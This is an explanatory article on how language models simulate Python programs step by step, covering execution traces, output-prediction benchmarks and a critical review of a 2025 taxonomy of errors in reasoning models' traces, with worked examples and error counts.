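# Errors in Language Models' Step-by-Step Simulation of Programs, and Why Correct Answers Can Hide Them

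## What does it mean for a language model to simulate a program?

A computer program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out one after another when it runs the program. A language model is trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Most research on language models and code is about their ability to write programs, but a model can also be given a finished program and an input and asked what the program will do. In this setting the model cannot run the code, so it has to work out the result by reading and writing, somewhat as a person does with pencil and paper. *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2024) calls this code simulation.

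Simulating programs has practical uses. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) mentions work such as diagnosing a failed proof about a program, where someone needs a variable's value at a particular point. Simulation is also attractive for studying how models reason, because anyone can run the code, record what happens at each line and compare the model's account with that record. For many other kinds of questions, only the correct answer is on record, and people can disagree about the correct steps.

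### A program and its trace

The Python program below finds the largest rise between neighbouring numbers in a list, such as the biggest day-to-day increase in temperature.

```
def largest_rise(xs):
    best = 0
    for i in range(1, len(xs)):
        d = xs[i] - xs[i-1]
        if d > best:
            best = d
    return best
```

The variables `xs`, `best`, `i` and `d` are labels for values that the program stores. The user supplies the list `xs`, and `len(xs)` is its length. Python numbers the positions in a list from 0, so `xs[0]` is the first element. In the loop, `i` runs from 1 to `len(xs) - 1`, starting at 1 because the first element has no predecessor. On each pass, the program computes the difference `d` between an element and the one before it. If `d` exceeds `best`, the program stores `d` as the new `best`.

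The *program state* is the values of all variables at one moment during execution. For the input [3, 10, 4, 9, 8], the state just after the first instruction consists of the list and `best = 0`, since `i` and `d` do not exist yet. *Control flow* is the order in which the instructions execute, which usually differs from their order on the page. Here the `for` line makes the computer repeat the indented lines, and the `if` line determines whether it executes `best = d`. The *execution trace* is the true sequence of instructions executed and program states, recorded by running the program.

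| Pass | i | Subtraction | d | Does d exceed best? | best afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 − 3 | 7 | yes | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 − 10 | −6 | no | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 − 4 | 5 | no | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 − 9 | −1 | no | 7 |

The program returns 7. The table shortens the trace to one row per pass through the loop. A full trace lists every line the computer visits inside the function and the state after each visit. This program's full trace has sixteen visits, counting each return to the loop line. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) defines a trace in this full sense, as source lines alternating with variable values.

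A *simulated trace* is the model's written account of the same sequence, produced without running the program. Some simulated traces are full tables like the one above, and others are a paragraph of prose that gives only a few of the values.

The length of a trace depends on the input as much as on the program. Given an empty list, `largest_rise` makes no passes through the loop and returns 0. Given a thousand numbers, it makes 999 passes, and the full trace of this seven-line program is about three thousand lines long. Both lists are *edge inputs*, valid inputs at the limits of what a program accepts.

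### The output-prediction task

The usual test of simulation is output prediction, in which the model receives a program and an input and must state the result. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) grades the answer by running the function on the input in Python and checking that the result equals what the model wrote. One of its sample functions removes every trailing "a" from a string, then every trailing "e". For the input "xxxxaaee", the first operation removes nothing because the string ends in "e", and the second removes "ee", so the right output is "xxxxaa". GPT-4, the best model in the comparison, answered "xxxx", the result of removing both letters without regard to the order.

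A few collections supply most of the programs in this research. CRUXEval consists of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. A language model generated them, and Gu and colleagues filtered them so that a good programmer could work through each in a minute or so. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced HumanEval+, which has 164 small programming tasks and about eighty times as many tests as HumanEval, the older set it was built from. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced a collection of dated problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, so that researchers can pick problems newer than a model's training data.

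HumanEval+ was originally a test of how well models write code. Researchers turn such a set into a simulation test by giving the model the reference solution and an input, then asking what the program outputs. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, did this with all 164 HumanEval+ tasks and 263 LiveCodeBench tasks of medium or hard difficulty. They gave each program five regular inputs, five edge inputs and two invalid ones, such as text where the program expects a number. New inputs do not fully rule out memorisation because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a model may already know the public program or its algorithm even if it has never seen the particular input.

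Scores on the short functions are now fairly high. GPT-4 reached 81% on CRUXEval's output prediction in 2024 when it wrote out its steps. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports 85.0% on the same task, and 91.4% on programs from HumanEval, for a code world model whose training included recordings of real Python executions. Longer executions remain harder. Chen and colleagues tested models without tools on 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, using one input with a shorter trace and one with a longer trace for each program. In one case, the same loop runs 5 times on the first input and 1,002 times on the second. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its high reasoning setting, gave the right final output in 93.0% of cases with the shorter traces and 77.0% with the longer ones.

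Chen and colleagues also asked for the *checkpoint state*, the program state at a chosen point in the execution. After the second pass of `largest_rise`, for example, it is `i = 2`, `d = −6`, `best = 7`. GPT-5.6 Sol got 65.5% of these states right inside a loop and 63.5% just after it. The longer trace may not be the only cause of the drop, because a longer input also changes the values, the branches taken and often the length of the answer, and the checkpoint questions require a structured reply.

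### From bare answers to written steps

The first models trained to simulate programs gave the output without writing any intermediate steps. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a recurrent neural network to read a short program character by character and then produce its output digit by digit. One of their sample programs starts from 8584, adds 920 eight times, adds two more constants and prints 25011. Their accuracy figures overstate the network's ability, because they gave it the correct preceding digits when it predicted each digit. In 2021, Nye and colleagues trained a much larger model to write the execution trace into a "scratchpad" before the answer. It answered 41.5% correctly on small synthetic programs, compared with 20% for a version that answered directly.

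Writing out intermediate steps helps because the model reads its own earlier text as it continues. Each step can use values already written, and a long calculation becomes many short ones. The same holds for the *chain of thought*, the general name for the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that intermediate values in an ordinary chain of thought just appear one after another, while a scratchpad stores them for later steps to reuse. The survey adds that a scratchpad does not check whether each state follows correctly from the last. If a model writes that 4 − 10 is 6, nothing in the procedure stops it from continuing with 6.

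A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, without being asked. This greatly improves output prediction. Across all four of their tasks, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol was correct 74.8% of the time with high reasoning, and in 25.2% of completed responses with minimum reasoning. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 63.8% and 8.6%. Each provider sets its own definitions and computing budgets for these settings, so comparisons between providers are rough, but the gap was at least 33 percentage points in every pair of results with reasoning on and off.

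### Outcome accuracy, process fidelity and faithfulness

*Outcome accuracy* is the share of cases in which the model's final answer matches the program's real output. In the notation that La Malfa and colleagues use, slightly simplified, it is

accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

where N is the number of cases, ŷᵢ the model's answer in case i, yᵢ the output of the real program, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A model that answers 7 for the example list scores a full point, whatever it wrote on the way there.

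*Process fidelity* is how closely the simulated trace matches the execution trace. A model that writes `d = 6` in the second pass of `largest_rise`, where the true value is −6, has a less faithful trace even though it still reaches the correct answer, 7. The *first divergence* is the earliest step at which the two traces differ.

Nye and colleagues scored outputs and whole traces separately on a set of short Python exercises. Their best model produced the right output for 46.0% of the test examples and a trace correct in every line for 41.9%. A version trained on much less data got 24.6% of the outputs right but only 6.7% of the traces. An exact trace includes the right output, so nearly three out of four of the weaker model's right answers came with a trace that had at least one mismatch. Exact matching is strict, since one wrong value fails the entire trace, and these models date from 2021.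 Even so, the results show that a model's accuracy on outputs can be much higher than its accuracy on the steps leading to them.

Most evaluations check only the final output. *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) objects that flawed reasoning can yield a correct output, and sound reasoning an incorrect one. Research on the traces themselves can also select them by outcome. Abdollahi and colleagues labelled errors only in traces that led to a wrong output or failed to recognise an invalid input, because they hypothesised that a wrong output indicates flawed reasoning. This is a sensible way to find errors, but the models' success rates were between 85% and 98%, so most of the traces were left unexamined.

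*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the written trace reflects the computation that produced the model's answer. Suppose a model gets the answer 7 directly from the biggest jump in the list, from 3 to 10, without stepping through the program, and then writes a correct four-row table. Its outcome accuracy and process fidelity are both perfect, but the trace is unfaithful because the table did not produce the answer.

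Such shortcuts are plausible. Chen and colleagues note that a model may simulate the updates one by one, derive a formula or recognise a familiar algorithm, and that its accuracy doesn't show which strategy it used. La Malfa and colleagues saw a clear case with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model. Given sorting programs and long lists, it stopped simulating and wrote down the numbers in order. Comparing a simulated trace with the real execution measures the trace's fidelity, but judging its faithfulness requires experiments on the model.

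### What counts as a trace

Researchers use the word "trace" for several kinds of text. *Raw reasoning* is the unedited chain of thought that the model generates before its answer. Providers may show it in full, replace it with a *summary*, or withhold it. An *explanation on request* is a step-by-step account that the user asks for in the prompt. La Malfa and colleagues' Chain of Simulation prompt, for example, instructs the model to go through the code line by line and write out the program trace.

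The same work on `largest_rise` could look different in each form. The raw text might contain `d = 6`, corrected to −6 on the next line, and an annotator would have to decide whether a corrected slip counts as an error. A summary might mention only that the program compares neighbours and that the largest rise is 7, leaving no value of `d` to check. An explanation on request might be a table that omits the slip. If the model had already reached 7 in hidden reasoning, that table would be a later reconstruction.

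This affects what one can conclude from error counts. If a pass of the loop is missing from a summary, readers can't tell from the text whether the model skipped it or the summary left it out. Comparisons between models are also less reliable if one provider shows the full text and another shows only a summary.

The scratchpad of Nye and colleagues is the clearest case. Its format is fixed, a program can compare it with the execution trace, and the answer is the value on its last line. At the other extreme, Chen and colleagues requested only the output and had no access to the sessions that produced it, so they do not classify wrong answers as arithmetic, copying or other mistakes.

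The study by Abdollahi and colleagues falls somewhere between. They prompted four reasoning models from four providers to write an explicit thinking process for each program and input, with attention to control flow and to how values move between variables. The text they labelled was therefore at least partly written on request, and they do not specify whether any of it is raw or summarised reasoning. Their error categories describe what the models displayed, and separate evidence would be needed to show that they also describe how the models computed their answers.

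## What kinds of error appear in the traces?

In November 2025, Abdollahi and colleagues published a taxonomy of the errors that reasoning models make when they simulate programs. It has nine categories, four of which divide into twelve subtypes. The study illustrates each with a case from its experiment. Several cases are printed imprecisely, and in two the value the study calls wrong matches what Python produces.

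### Programs, inputs and models

The 427 programs are short, averaging 8 lines in the HumanEval+ part and 12 in the LiveCodeBench part. The LiveCodeBench programs also branch more, with an average cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program) of 5, compared with 3.1 for HumanEval+.

Each program has twelve inputs. The regular ones are tests from the original collections. To vary them, the researchers divided each program's possible inputs into non-overlapping groups and picked values from every group. For the edge inputs, they set parameters to their smallest and largest allowed values and added cases such as zeros, empty strings and single-element lists. They wrote the invalid inputs by hand and ran them to confirm that the program raised an error.

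One of the programs, `parse_nested_parens`, takes a text made of groups of parentheses and returns the deepest level of nesting in each group. For the regular input `(()()) ((())) () ((())())`, the right output is [2, 3, 1, 3]. One edge input is a single pair of parentheses enclosing a hundred pairs `()`. The answer is [2], but the program must read 202 characters to find it. One invalid input is a call to the function without any text.

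Abdollahi and colleagues gave 5,124 pairs of program and input to each of four reasoning models that were current in mid-2025: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They collected 20,496 predictions in total.

### How the annotators labelled a failed trace

Three of the researchers independently read the failed traces, those that ended in a wrong output or missed an invalid input, and recorded two things about each.

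The first label is the location of the error, meaning the statement where the trace first diverges. The study sorts these locations into five types: `for` loops, `while` loops, `if` statements, print statements and "basic statements", which include assignments and arithmetic updates. The second label is the reason the trace as a whole went wrong. In one of Claude's traces for `parse_nested_parens`, for instance, the location is a basic statement, a call to Python's `split()` function, and the reason is that Claude misjudged what `split()` does.

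Annotators have to read the trace to classify an error, because a wrong output rarely shows which error caused it. Suppose a model simulates `largest_rise` on the list [3, 10, 4, 9, 8] and answers 5, but the program returns 7. At least three different mistakes lead to that answer.

| Mistake in the trace | `best` after passes 1 to 4 | Category |
|---|---|---|
| None (the real execution) | 7, 7, 7, 7 | – |
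| Reads the 10 in the list as 1 | 0, 3, 5, 5 | Misread input |
| Leaves out `best = d` in pass 1 | 0, 0, 5, 5 | Skipped statement |
| Judges in pass 3 that 5 exceeds 7 | 7, 7, 5, 5 | Control flow |

Three further authors reviewed the labels. The group settled disagreements by discussion but did not report how often the annotators had agreed beforehand. All six then grouped the reasons into categories by open card sorting, in which researchers put each case on a card, sort similar cards into piles, and name the piles last. The categories therefore come from the failures themselves, which helps with errors that nobody expected. But the method doesn't guarantee that the piles follow a single principle or that each card fits in only one of them.

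The study's breakdown of errors into nine categories covers only regular and edge inputs, and none of the categories is for accepting an invalid input.

| Category | What goes wrong | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | A calculation, conversion or count gives the wrong value | Arithmetic; type conversion; bitwise operations; counting and length; number representation; special values |
| Indexing | The trace uses the wrong element or stretch of a sequence | Wrong window; wrong loop direction |
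| Control flow | The trace gets a condition wrong and takes the wrong path | `if` condition; loop condition |
| Skipped statements | The trace leaves out steps that the program executes | – |
| Misreported final output | The trace reaches the right result, but the answer differs from it | – |
| Misread input | The trace starts from a wrong reading of the input | – |
| Misjudged built-in or library function | The trace gives the wrong result for a function that comes with Python | – |
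| Hallucination | The trace contains a result unconnected to the execution | Invented number; invented runtime error |
| Failure to verify | The trace relies on a plausible claim that it never checks | – |

### Computation errors

The simplest case is an addition. HumanEval-130, the task with that number in the collection, builds a sequence of numbers. Each term at an even position i is 1 + i/2. Each later term at an odd position is the sum of the two terms before it, plus 1, plus (i + 1)/2. At i = 3 this gives 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2, which is 8, but Gemini wrote 9. (Strictly, Python gives 8.0, because its `/` operator produces a floating-point number even when it divides one whole number by another.)

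The error then carries into the later odd terms. Term 5 should be 3 + 8 + 1 + 3 = 15 but becomes 16, and term 7 should be 24 but becomes 25. The even terms stay correct because they depend only on i. The annotators looked for the first divergence because an exact comparison with the execution trace would show a mismatch at every odd term from term 3 onwards, although the model made only one mistake.

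Conversion errors occur when a program changes a value from one type to another. In LiveCodeBench-80, Claude had to evaluate `bin()`, which writes a whole number in binary. For example, `bin(19)` returns the text `0b10011`, since 19 = 16 + 2 + 1. The number Claude had to convert was a 1 followed by many zeros, and its binary form is nearly sixty digits long. Working it out by hand takes nearly sixty successive halvings, and a mistake in any remainder makes the result wrong.

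The example of a bitwise error is less obvious. A bitwise operation works on the binary digits of numbers, and XOR gives 1 wherever the digits of two numbers differ. In LiveCodeBench-14, Gemini got the XOR of 2⁶⁴ − 1 and −2⁶³ wrong. According to the Python documentation's *Built-in Types* page, Python calculates as though a number had infinitely many sign bits, so a negative number has an endless row of 1s on its left. A small version of the same problem is the XOR of 15 and −8:

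```
 15  =  ...0 1111
 -8  =  ...1 1000
XOR  =  ...1 0111  =  -9
```

In a language that keeps only four binary digits, 1111 and 1000 would give 0111, which is 7. With the original numbers, Python gives −2⁶³ − 1, while ordinary 64-bit arithmetic gives 2⁶³ − 1. A model that applied the fixed-width rule would therefore get even the sign wrong. The published case does not include the value Gemini gave, so this is only one possible explanation of its error.

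Counting errors can occur without difficult arithmetic. The task in HumanEval-111 is to find the most frequent letters in a collection and how many times each occurs. Given a collection of 50 "a"s and 50 "b"s, Gemini correctly found a tie but counted 48 of each.

The published example of a number-representation error is not an error as described. HumanEval-2 returns the part of a number after the decimal point, and Abdollahi and colleagues report that Gemini wrongly stored 72999331.86348532 as 72999331.8634853214025497. Computers hold such numbers as binary fractions, and most decimal fractions have no exact binary form, as the Python documentation's *Floating Point Arithmetic* page explains. For numbers of this size, the values that Python can store are 2⁻²⁶ (about 0.000000015) apart. The one nearest to 72999331.86348532 is, to sixteen decimal places, the value Gemini gave, so the program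 returns 0.8634853214025497. Either the trace went wrong somewhere else or the description mixes up the two values.

The last subtype concerns the special floating-point values `inf` and `-inf` (positive and negative infinity) and NaN ("not a number"), which results when an operation has no meaningful value. Adding `-inf` and `inf` gives NaN, but in HumanEval-21 Gemini treated the sum as 0, as if the infinities cancelled out. The study prints the expression as `float('-inf + inf')`, which Python would reject because `float()` can convert text such as "inf" or "nan" into a number but does not carry out a sum written inside the text. The intended expression was presumably `float('-inf') + float('inf')`.

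### Indexing and control flow errors

In LiveCodeBench-36, the study's example of a wrong window, Gemini reached `s[13]`, the fourteenth element of the sequence `s`, and treated it as equal to `s[14]`. The two were different, so Gemini's trace missed a change that the program would have detected.

The other subtype is going through a sequence in the wrong direction. Loops in Python often use `range(start, stop, step)`, which begins at `start`, moves by `step` each time and ends before it reaches `stop`. In HumanEval-59, a program that finds the largest prime factor of a number, Claude had to evaluate `range(-11, 0, -1)`. It took this to mean −11, −10 and so on up to −1, which is the sequence for `range(-11, 0, 1)`. A step of −1 instead moves down from −11, away from 0. According to O'Reilly's *Python in a Nutshell*, a range with a negative step is empty whenever its start is less than or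 equal to its stop. The loop therefore runs zero times, but Claude's trace contains eleven passes.

The range's endpoints suggest a negative input, which would be unusual in ordinary use because people normally factor only positive numbers. Edge inputs like this one test whether a reader traces the code carefully, since a reader who skims the line will assume that the loop body runs.

Control flow errors are wrong decisions about which statement runs next. In LiveCodeBench-332, Gemini recorded the condition `s[9] == s[8]` as true when it was false, and so followed the wrong branch of an `if` statement. In LiveCodeBench-75, DeepSeek misjudged a loop condition, simulated an iteration that the program never runs, and returned the wrong value as a result.

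An error of this kind can distort the trace more than a wrong number, since the trace may then include statements that the real program never reaches. In `largest_rise`, an extra pass with `i = 5` would look up `xs[5]` in a list whose last position is 4. Running that lookup would stop the program with an error, so the trace can only continue if the model makes up a value. A wrong branch can also be harmless if both branches leave the relevant variables unchanged.

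### Skipped statements and misreported outputs

A trace has skipped statements when it omits steps that matter for the result, often by jumping ahead to the end. In LiveCodeBench-76, Gemini left out statements that updated a value inside a loop, so the value was out of date by the end. Leaving out steps can be safe, as when a person tracing a loop of a thousand passes writes down only some of them but knows what the others do to each variable. The annotators had reason to call Gemini's omission an error because the final result depended on the missing updates.

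A misreported output is a mistake at the last step. On LiveCodeBench-54, Gemini correctly worked out the output string, `aaayyyaba`, but swapped the last two letters when it joined the characters for the final answer, writing `aaayyyaab`. Abdollahi and colleagues describe such cases as a disconnect between the internal reasoning and the external output. A more cautious description is that the written steps and the written answer disagree, since both are text that the model produced. The trace fails on outcome accuracy, although its process fidelity is almost perfect.

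### Misread inputs

The misread-input category covers strings read incorrectly, wrong input lengths and overlooked restrictions on the input. Every later step may still be correct for the wrong input. In the table of mistakes for `largest_rise`, the trace with 10 misread as 1 has correct subtractions and comparisons for the misread list.

The study's example is doubtful, however. For LiveCodeBench-289, Abdollahi and colleagues print the input string as `00110101101100101011001101`, give its length as 28 and report that Gemini wrongly computed 26. Split into groups of four, the string is 0011 0101 1011 0010 1011 0011 01, which makes six full groups and two more digits, so Gemini's answer of 26 is right for the string as printed. Perhaps the authors dropped two digits when they copied the string into the paper, in which case the label could still be correct. Otherwise, the annotators miscounted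 the string and the label is wrong.

### Misjudged built-in and library functions

Python comes with many ready-made functions whose code does not appear in the programs that call them, so a model simulating such a program has to know each function's rules and apply them. Abdollahi and colleagues call mistakes in doing this "native API misevaluation" (an API is the set of functions that a piece of software offers to programmers). Their examples include wrong assumptions about default settings, such as the order in which a function sorts its results, and confusion between similar functions.

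The `split()` case is of this type. The function cuts a text into pieces by rules that depend on how the program calls it, and the model has to remember these rules because it cannot work them out from the code. `split(' ')` cuts at every single space and keeps any empty pieces, while `split()` treats a run of spaces as one separator and ignores spaces at either end. One of the edge inputs for `parse_nested_parens` is the text `((()))` followed by a space, repeated twenty times. On this input, `split()` returns 20 pieces and `split(' ')` returns 21, the last of them empty. If the program then measures the nesting in every piece, including the empty one, the output has an extra 0 at the end.

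The second example, HumanEval-162, is difficult for a different reason. The program uses `hashlib.md5()` to compute the MD5 hash of a text, a kind of fingerprint usually written as 32 hexadecimal digits. The computer pads the text, cuts it into 64-byte blocks and puts each block through 64 steps of addition, bitwise operations and rotation on 32-bit numbers. Each step feeds into the next, and changing one letter of the text produces a very different hash. A person could in principle do this on paper, but would need a lot of patience and would have to get every digit right.

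Claude gave a wrong result. The study describes it as an incorrect "hash type", which could mean a hash of another kind or the wrong digits. Either way, to answer correctly the model would have had to carry out the whole MD5 calculation in text or have seen that particular hash before, because knowing how MD5 works would not have been enough. By contrast, a model that knows the convention for `split()` can apply it in one line.

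### Hallucinations and failures to verify

In language model research, "hallucination" usually means a confident statement without any basis. Abdollahi and colleagues use the term for results that have no connection to the actual execution, and they distinguish two subtypes.

One kind of error is the invented number. HumanEval-106 builds a list in which the element at an odd position i is the sum of the numbers from 1 to i, and the element at an even position i is i factorial, the product of those numbers. Claude's even elements were correct through position 28, where the value has 30 digits. The value at position 30 is 870 times as large, and from there on Claude wrote down large numbers instead of computing them. Approximate values don't help in this task, because Python's integers have unlimited precision and the correct output contains every digit.

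The other subtype is an invented runtime error, in which the model reports a failure that does not occur. For HumanEval-36, Gemini gave the output as "Time Limit Exceeded", the verdict that programming-contest sites give when they stop a slow program. Python imposes no such limit, and the program eventually finishes with an ordinary result. Gemini may have been right that the program is slow, but it gave a contest site's verdict when the task was to give the program's output.

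The ninth category is for reasoning that sounds plausible but omits a necessary check. The example comes from HumanEval-59 again, the program for the largest prime factor. The input was 13195, which is 5 × 7 × 13 × 29, so the right answer is 29. Claude answered 2639. That number does divide 13195, since 5 × 2639 = 13195, but it is not prime, because 2639 = 7 × 13 × 29. (The study gives the input once as 13194, which 2639 does not divide, so this must be a misprint.)

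The actual program searches downwards from the large numbers. Between 13195 and 29 it finds ten divisors, from 2639 down to 35, and rejects them all because none is prime. Claude stopped at the first, 2639. Dividing it by 7 would have ruled it out, but the trace contains no such test.

### Where the categories overlap

Abdollahi and colleagues wrote guidelines for each category, and they acknowledge that some subjectivity remains. Their own examples show how much room there is.

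In one trace, Gemini counted 100 letters as 96. The study classifies this as a computation error, a category that includes miscounting the length of a collection. But the letters were the program's input, so the mistake also fits the definition of a misread input, which includes confusing the input's length. Deciding between the two would require more detail in the trace. For example, a copied list with four letters missing would point to misreading.

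Two of Gemini's other errors look almost identical. It treated `s[13]` and `s[14]` as equal when they differed, and did the same with `s[8]` and `s[9]`. The taxonomy classifies the first as an indexing error and the second as a control flow error. The descriptions alone don't account for the different labels, but the surrounding traces might. For example, Gemini may have lost its place in the sequence in the first case, and read both elements correctly but compared them wrongly in the second.

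The empty range error could fit three categories. It counts as an indexing error because Claude went through the numbers in the wrong direction, and as a misjudged built-in function because `range` is built into Python. It could also be a control flow error, since the trace entered a loop that the program never enters. Accepting 2639 as a prime factor is both a failure to verify and a mistake in evaluating a condition that the program tests. The MD5 hash could count as a computation error because the function consists of arithmetic, or as an invented number if Claude wrote down digits without computing them.

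The location label is more stable than the category label. Anyone with the execution trace can confirm that the first divergence in the empty-range example is at the `for` line, but choosing a category requires judging what kind of mistake happened there.

### Symptoms and causes

Some of the nine trace-level labels describe symptoms, although Abdollahi and colleagues present them all as potential root causes of the failed reasoning. "Skipped statements" and "misreported final output" describe what a reader sees in the trace. A model might skip an update because it lost track of the loop, to keep a long trace short, or because it wrongly concluded that the update made no difference, and the label would be the same in each case. Similarly, "hallucination" records that a number has no basis but doesn't explain why the model produced it.

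Computation, indexing and control flow errors are named after the part of the program's work that went wrong, which narrows down the cause but does not identify it. For example, when Gemini wrote 9 instead of 8, it may have added incorrectly or miscopied one of the four numbers from earlier in the trace.

Within the written text, misread inputs and misjudged functions come closest to being causes. If the model starts with the wrong list or the wrong rule for `split()` and every later step follows correctly, the first mistake explains the rest of the trace, but the reason for that mistake remains unknown. Giving the model the same function with other inputs could help explain it. Consistent mistakes would suggest that the model has the rule wrong, while occasional ones would suggest a slip.

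"Failure to verify" describes a missing check rather than the cause of an error. Almost every error in the taxonomy would fit this description, since recounting the letters or rechecking the sum would have exposed those mistakes too. The category is informative only if the annotators reserve it for cases where the program itself requires a check, as it does with the prime factor.

Other classifications group errors by their source. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) describes an earlier taxonomy that sorts mistakes in model-written code by whether the code conflicts with the user's intent, the surrounding code or knowledge about the world. A similar division of the nine categories would group misread inputs with numbers copied wrongly from an earlier step, because both conflict with text in the model's context. A wrong rule for `split()` would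 belong in a separate group for gaps in knowledge about Python.

The choice matters because Abdollahi and colleagues match their proposed remedies to the categories, such as calculation tools for computation errors and stricter handling of the input for misreads. A calculator will not help if the model gives it the wrong list. A cause outside the taxonomy would need a different remedy. *Debugging code world models*, for example, attributes some failures to traces so long that they reach the limit on how much text the model may produce. An annotator who saw only the missing steps might well label such a trace "skipped statements".

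## How common is each kind of error, and how far can the counts be trusted?

Abdollahi and colleagues tested four reasoning models on two collections, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench. The models gave a wrong output for 1,424 of 17,080 valid inputs, or about 8%, and failed to recognise 292 of 3,416 invalid inputs. Success rates ranged from 85.5% to 98.2%, depending on the model, collection and input type. The table pools the study's failure counts for both collections.

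| Model | Regular inputs | Edge inputs | Invalid inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 97.7% | 91.1% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.8% | 87.7% | 88.3% |

Every model did worse on edge inputs than on regular ones. The study used equal numbers of both, and the models failed 921 times on edge inputs and 503 times on regular ones. Abdollahi and colleagues report roughly twice as many failures on edge inputs for all models, but the ratio ranges from 1.5 for Claude to 3.8 for o4-mini. o4-mini was clearly the best model on regular inputs, but on edge inputs it failed about as often as Gemini (191 and 190 times). Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that edge inputs are more complex and rarer in training data. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

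They also report that every model failed more often on LiveCodeBench, the harder collection. Part of the reason is that LiveCodeBench has more programs. DeepSeek and Claude had lower success rates on LiveCodeBench for all three input types, but o4-mini had slightly higher ones for regular inputs (98.1% against 97.0%) and edge inputs (91.9% against 89.8%).

Newer models have replaced all four, so these success rates do not show what current models can do, and the mix of errors may also have changed.

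### The error categories

The study reports the number of errors in each category by model, collection and input type, but only for regular and edge inputs. These counts add up to 1,400 errors.

| Category | Claude | DeepSeek | Gemini | o4-mini | Regular | Edge | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 190 | 224 | 120 | 136 | 191 | 479 | 670 | 48% |
| Indexing | 52 | 29 | 35 | 11 | 72 | 55 | 127 | 9% |
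| Misreported final output | 20 | 31 | 41 | 24 | 50 | 66 | 116 | 8% |
| Skipped statements | 60 | 32 | 13 | 8 | 59 | 54 | 113 | 8% |
| Failure to verify | 19 | 32 | 29 | 19 | 36 | 63 | 99 | 7% |
| Misread input | 27 | 27 | 27 | 16 | 26 | 71 | 97 | 7% |
| Control flow | 40 | 21 | 20 | 8 | 35 | 54 | 89 | 6% |
| Misjudged built-in or library function | 18 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 21 | 34 | 55 | 4% |
| Hallucination | 11 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 29 | 34 | 2% |
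| All | 437 | 418 | 308 | 237 | 495 | 905 | 1,400 | 100% |

Computation errors make up 48% of the total, and no other category reaches 10%. The 48% covers six subtypes, including arithmetic errors, and the study does not give separate numbers for them.

Edge inputs produce 410 more errors than regular inputs, and 288 of these are computation errors. Misread inputs rise from 26 to 71 and hallucinations from 5 to 29, while indexing errors and skipped statements become slightly less common. This may be because many edge inputs set a parameter to its largest allowed value. The model then has to calculate with longer numbers and copy and count longer lists, but the program's logic is not necessarily harder to follow.

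The share of computation errors also depends on which programs the researchers chose. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) notes that CRUXEval's creators deliberately left arithmetic operations out of its functions to focus on understanding the program itself. The same four models would probably have made fewer computation errors on CRUXEval, although they could still have miscounted characters.

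A single program can have a large effect on a small category. Each program has ten valid inputs, and four models attempted each input, so one program can produce up to 40 errors. If the models failed on most inputs of the MD5 program, that program alone could account for a large part of the 55 errors with built-in and library functions. HumanEval+ accounts for 45 of the 55. Abdollahi and colleagues attribute this to HumanEval+ having more problems that depend on the details of library functions, but a few programs with repeated failures would produce the same numbers.

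Throughout the study, models often failed more than once on the same program. Claude's 127 failures on regular LiveCodeBench inputs came from only 74 programs. The 1,400 errors are therefore not all independent, and a different selection of programs could considerably change the counts in the smaller categories.

### Differences between the models

Computation errors are the largest category for every model, but their share ranges from 39% of Gemini's errors to 57% of o4-mini's. o4-mini had the largest increase in computation errors on edge inputs, from 20 on regular inputs to 116 on edge inputs. DeepSeek's count rose from 82 to 142.

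Claude skipped statements 60 times, more than the other three models combined, and made 40 of the 89 control flow errors. Gemini misreported the final output more often than any other model, 41 times, although it made fewer errors overall than Claude or DeepSeek. These differences could come from how the models write their traces as well as how they compute. Annotators have more reason to record a skipped statement when a trace is short, and more places to find a wrong number when it includes every step.

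Abdollahi and colleagues write that Gemini and o4-mini produced roughly 50% fewer failures than Claude and DeepSeek. This is about right for o4-mini, which had 46% fewer than Claude and 43% fewer than DeepSeek. Gemini had only 30% fewer than Claude and 26% fewer than DeepSeek.

### Where the failures begin

For 1,399 failed traces, the study also reports the type of statement at which the trace first diverged from the real execution.

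| Type of statement | HumanEval+ regular | HumanEval+ edge | LiveCodeBench regular | LiveCodeBench edge | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic statement | 89 | 174 | 169 | 314 | 746 | 53% |
| `for` loop | 17 | 41 | 81 | 101 | 240 | 17% |
| `if` statement | 16 | 43 | 35 | 59 | 153 | 11% |
| Print statement | 16 | 49 | 36 | 42 | 143 | 10% |
| `while` loop | 12 | 32 | 26 | 47 | 117 | 8% |

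More than half of the failures begin at basic statements, such as assignments and arithmetic updates. These statements may just be more common than loops or conditions, so the count does not show that they are harder to simulate. In the example program `largest_rise` with its five-number list, 6 of the 16 visits are to assignments, 5 to the `for` line, 4 to the `if` line and 1 to the `return` line. Comparing the difficulty of different statements would require dividing the failures at each type by the number of times the programs executed it. The study does not report those numbers.

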